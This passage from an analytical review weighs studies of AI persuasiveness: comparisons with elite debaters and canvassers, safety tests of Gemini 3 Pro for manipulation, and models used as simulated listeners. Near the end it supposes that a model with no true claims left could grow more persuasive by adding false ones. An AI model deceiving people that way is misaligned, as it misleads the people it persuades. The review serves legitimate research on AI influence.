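|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4 | 6.9 | +3.5 |
| OpenAI | −0.4 | 3.8 | +4.2 |
| Google | 1.8 | 2.9 | +1.1 |

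All three leads grew, as expected if newer models are more persuasive. But each change has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points from chance differences between participants, and an unusually poor result for Grok 4 in the second experiment would enlarge all three leads at once. The participants in the second experiment also all initially disagreed with the position the models argued for, which changes how far each model could move them. The changes are also weak evidence about the effect of compute, because GPT-5 did not have the hundredfold increase in training compute that earlier GPT generations had.

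In Google's own tests, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro showed "no significant uplift versus prior models" in how effectively it manipulates people (*Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025). Manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, is narrower than persuasion, and an experiment can easily miss a gain of one or two points. Still, the tests should have detected a large jump between generations.

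*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the method behind that result and applies it to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The study tested only Gemini 3 Pro, so it can't show how persuasiveness changes with training compute. The model's effects differed by country and by whether the conversation was about public policy, finance or health, so a trend measured in British politics may not hold elsewhere.

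### AI against expert persuaders

The comparison of AI with elite debaters is part of a larger project by Hackenburg and colleagues ("the expert study"). They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which an AI or a human tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. The AI was one of six models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4.20.

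In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten UK policies and rated their agreement with it before and after. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average, and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

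| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row uses only the AI's results from the same experiment, which were about a point higher than the average used in the other rows. The coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed debaters how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. Debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). They matched the AI only when it was limited to human length and speed, where the difference was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

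The fourth experiment measured behaviour by having Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each ask people to give Save the Children part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, gives the difference as 10.8 pence, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.

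Hackenburg and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.6 for the donation experiment because it had consistently been the most persuasive model in the other experiments. Clark ranks the two Claude models above the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. All the models in the first three experiments used the information prompt. If GPT-5.4 responds to that prompt as badly as GPT-5 did, this ranking understates how persuasive GPT-5.4 can be.

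### Why beating experts does not give a slope

The expert study shows that current models are very persuasive, but not that more training compute made them so. If all six models had the same effect, the AI would still beat every group of people in the table by the same margin, and the slope on compute would be zero.

Much of AI's apparent progress against humans since 2024 could come from a change to a format that suits AI. In 2024, the best models in the message study were about as persuasive as human authors in a comparison of 200-word messages. Two years later, AI beat champion debaters in live conversations, where its advantage over coached debaters depended on long, fast replies.

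The conversation study offers a closer comparison, which shows no sign of a rise in persuasiveness. In that study, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 15 points with the information prompt. The six models in the expert study moved it by about 13 on average with the same strategy, although most of them are newer. The issues and participants were different, and a reward model chose the replies in some of the earlier conversations. These differences could hide a real gain of a few points.

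Even with published compute figures, a few new models would give only a rough estimate of the slope. Suppose four companies disclosed the exact compute of one model each, and the models were evenly spaced over a tenfold range. Models with equal compute differ in persuasiveness by about 1.2 points (the standard deviation in the conversation study), so the slope would have a margin of error of at least 3 points, about twice the slope itself. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 70 models spread over a tenfold range, or about 17 over a hundredfold range. Small models with known compute therefore remain useful even for questions about the largest ones, because they widen the range.

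### AI models as listeners

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have one model persuade another and measure how much the second model's answers change. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) gives both models invented personas and compares the distribution of the listener's answers before and after an argument. Roy would have preferred human listeners but lacked the time and resources. Roy assumes that models trained on human writing hold beliefs with roughly the same distribution as human beliefs.

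One way to test that presumption is to check whether AI listeners rank persuaders as people do. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten models could change another model's attitude in one experiment and other models' votes in a second. Four of the ten are identical or closely related to models that Chen and colleagues tested on people.

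| Model | People won over (points) | Average shift in an AI listener | Success with AI voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 4.87 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5 (people), GPT-5.2 (AI listeners) | 15.6 | 2.69 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 5.21 | 92.7% |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 3.62 | 79.2% |

The models' ranking in the first AI test has no correlation with their ranking in the human test, and in the voting test the rank correlation is −0.6. Four models are too few to prove that results from AI listeners are misleading, and the topics also differed between the tests. But the comparison provides no evidence that AI listeners agree with human participants, which would be needed to justify replacing one with the other.

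Liu and colleagues also conclude from the voting test that persuasiveness doesn't depend on size alone. They cite two models that did better than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they call "larger" although their list of models gives no size for either. The four open models with published sizes offer some support for the conclusion. Seed-OSS, with 36 billion parameters, did better in both tests than MiniMax-M2.1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2, which have between 230 billion and a trillion. However, parameter totals are a poor guide to compute here because Kimi-K2 is a mixture of experts. By contrast, more capable models were more persuasive in an earlier experiment with people, according to the report's summary of it.

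The effect of a model's size on its persuasiveness depends on which model it is trying to persuade. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had seven open models label short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, one was shown the other's label and explanation and could then change its own. Larger models seemed more persuasive on average, but mostly because of cases in which a model was paired with a copy of itself. Among pairs of different models, larger models had no consistent advantage. Small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as larger models from the same family, although small Qwen models had little influence on large ones.

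The cases in which a model disagrees with a copy of itself are an unusual basis for comparing model sizes, because they include only texts to which the model gives different answers on different runs. The tasks also differ from political persuasion, since a model that changes a wrong label after reading a good explanation has simply corrected a mistake.

The listener mattered more than the speaker. Across models and tasks, susceptibility to influence had a standard deviation of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for persuasiveness. Liu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a small Qwen model to resist persuasion, which reduced its average opinion shift by about 60%. Changing the listener can even reverse the ranking of two speakers. GPT-4o moved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that lacked this training further than Llama-3.1-405B did, but Llama did slightly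 better with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A persuasiveness curve based on AI listeners would therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of listener.

AI listeners can also be persuaded by arguments that would not move most people. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary language models changed their beliefs more in response to trivial arguments than to serious ones. In one conversation about internet censorship, serious arguments raised a listener's belief from 0.027 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1, while trivial ones raised it to 0.92. A listener with an explicit probabilistic model of its beliefs resisted the trivial arguments better, so the problem may be partly fixable, although responding like a person involves more than resisting bad arguments.

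Akbulut and colleagues point out that tests with simulated users are only as realistic as the simulation. Researchers could check how realistic a simulated user is with the ten chat-tuned models from the conversation study, whose effects on people range from 1.2 to 8.7 points. If the simulated user's responses reproduced the order of those effects and roughly the gaps between them, its scores for newer models would be more trustworthy. Those scores would still need to be confirmed with people, because a simulated user that responds realistically to weak persuaders might not do so with much stronger ones.

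### Reasons for a continued rise and for a limit

The best argument that persuasiveness will keep rising is that newer models can give people more information in each conversation. In the expert study, AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers limited how much and how fast it could write. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. If larger models know more and can find more relevant facts, they should continue to become more persuasive.

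The limited AI's results allow a rough estimate of how much information this would take. Cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 came with a loss of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per halving. At that rate, an AI would need about 57 claims to gain the 1.59 points that a tenfold increase in compute adds on average, and about 87 to match the gain from a hundredfold increase.

People's attention would soon limit how much information an AI could usefully add. In a typical six-turn conversation, the AI wrote nearly 1,800 words. At a normal reading speed of around 240 words a minute, that takes more than 7 minutes to read, about half the length of a typical conversation (14 minutes). Reading 87 claims at the same density would take 17 minutes. A model could put more claims into each sentence, but at some point people will skim, forget or leave. More information can probably increase persuasion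 somewhat further, but the gains probably won't continue over many more tenfold increases in compute.

The number of claims may also matter less than the correlation suggests. After coaching, the debaters made only about 4 or 5 claims per conversation but were as persuasive as the limited AI, which made 12. Chen and colleagues found almost no association between a model's use of sources and numbers and how much it persuaded people. People shifted more in conversations where the model suggested a concrete action, such as calling a representative. But neither study assigned the number of claims at random, and a model may suggest actions mainly to people who already seem convinced. If facts are not what persuades people, then a newer model's knowing more of them is a weaker reason to expect it to be more persuasive.

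Persuasiveness may also stop rising when models run out of true things to say. The conversation study supports this possibility, since it suggested that extra inaccurate claims added almost nothing. In the expert study, however, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people largely couldn't tell them apart. If that result is right, a model that runs out of true claims can become more persuasive by adding false ones, unless its developer trains or instructs it not to.

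Some people also resist persuasion. Among those who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. That is a large effect, but about half of the opponents still did not support the policy. AI's advantage over humans was 8.7 points among people with fairly low initial agreement and 3.7 points among those with fairly high agreement, partly because the second group had less room to move up the scale.

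The tie between the limited AI and the coached debaters may also mean that short replies can only persuade so much. The two are very different persuaders, yet both wrote between 55 and 59 words at a time and moved opinion by just under 10 points. This resembles the prediction that a competent author soon has little left to improve in a single message. But it is only one comparison, and it didn't include small models under the same limits, so it can't show whether more compute still makes short replies more persuasive.

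### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Hackenburg and colleagues give reasons both for and against expecting these effects outside an experiment. People gave away real money, and campaigns already hold text conversations with voters. But the participants were paid to spend about fifteen minutes with a stranger, and few people would choose to do that with a political chatbot. AI's effect on opinion also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) in a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, and its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If the 1.59 points gained from a tenfold increase in compute fade at the same rate, about 0.2 would remain. Reach may matter more than persuasiveness, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is. For a campaign whose model moves opinion by about 13 points,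 as in the expert study, ten times the training compute would increase the effect of each conversation by about 12%, while holding twice as many conversations would double the total effect.
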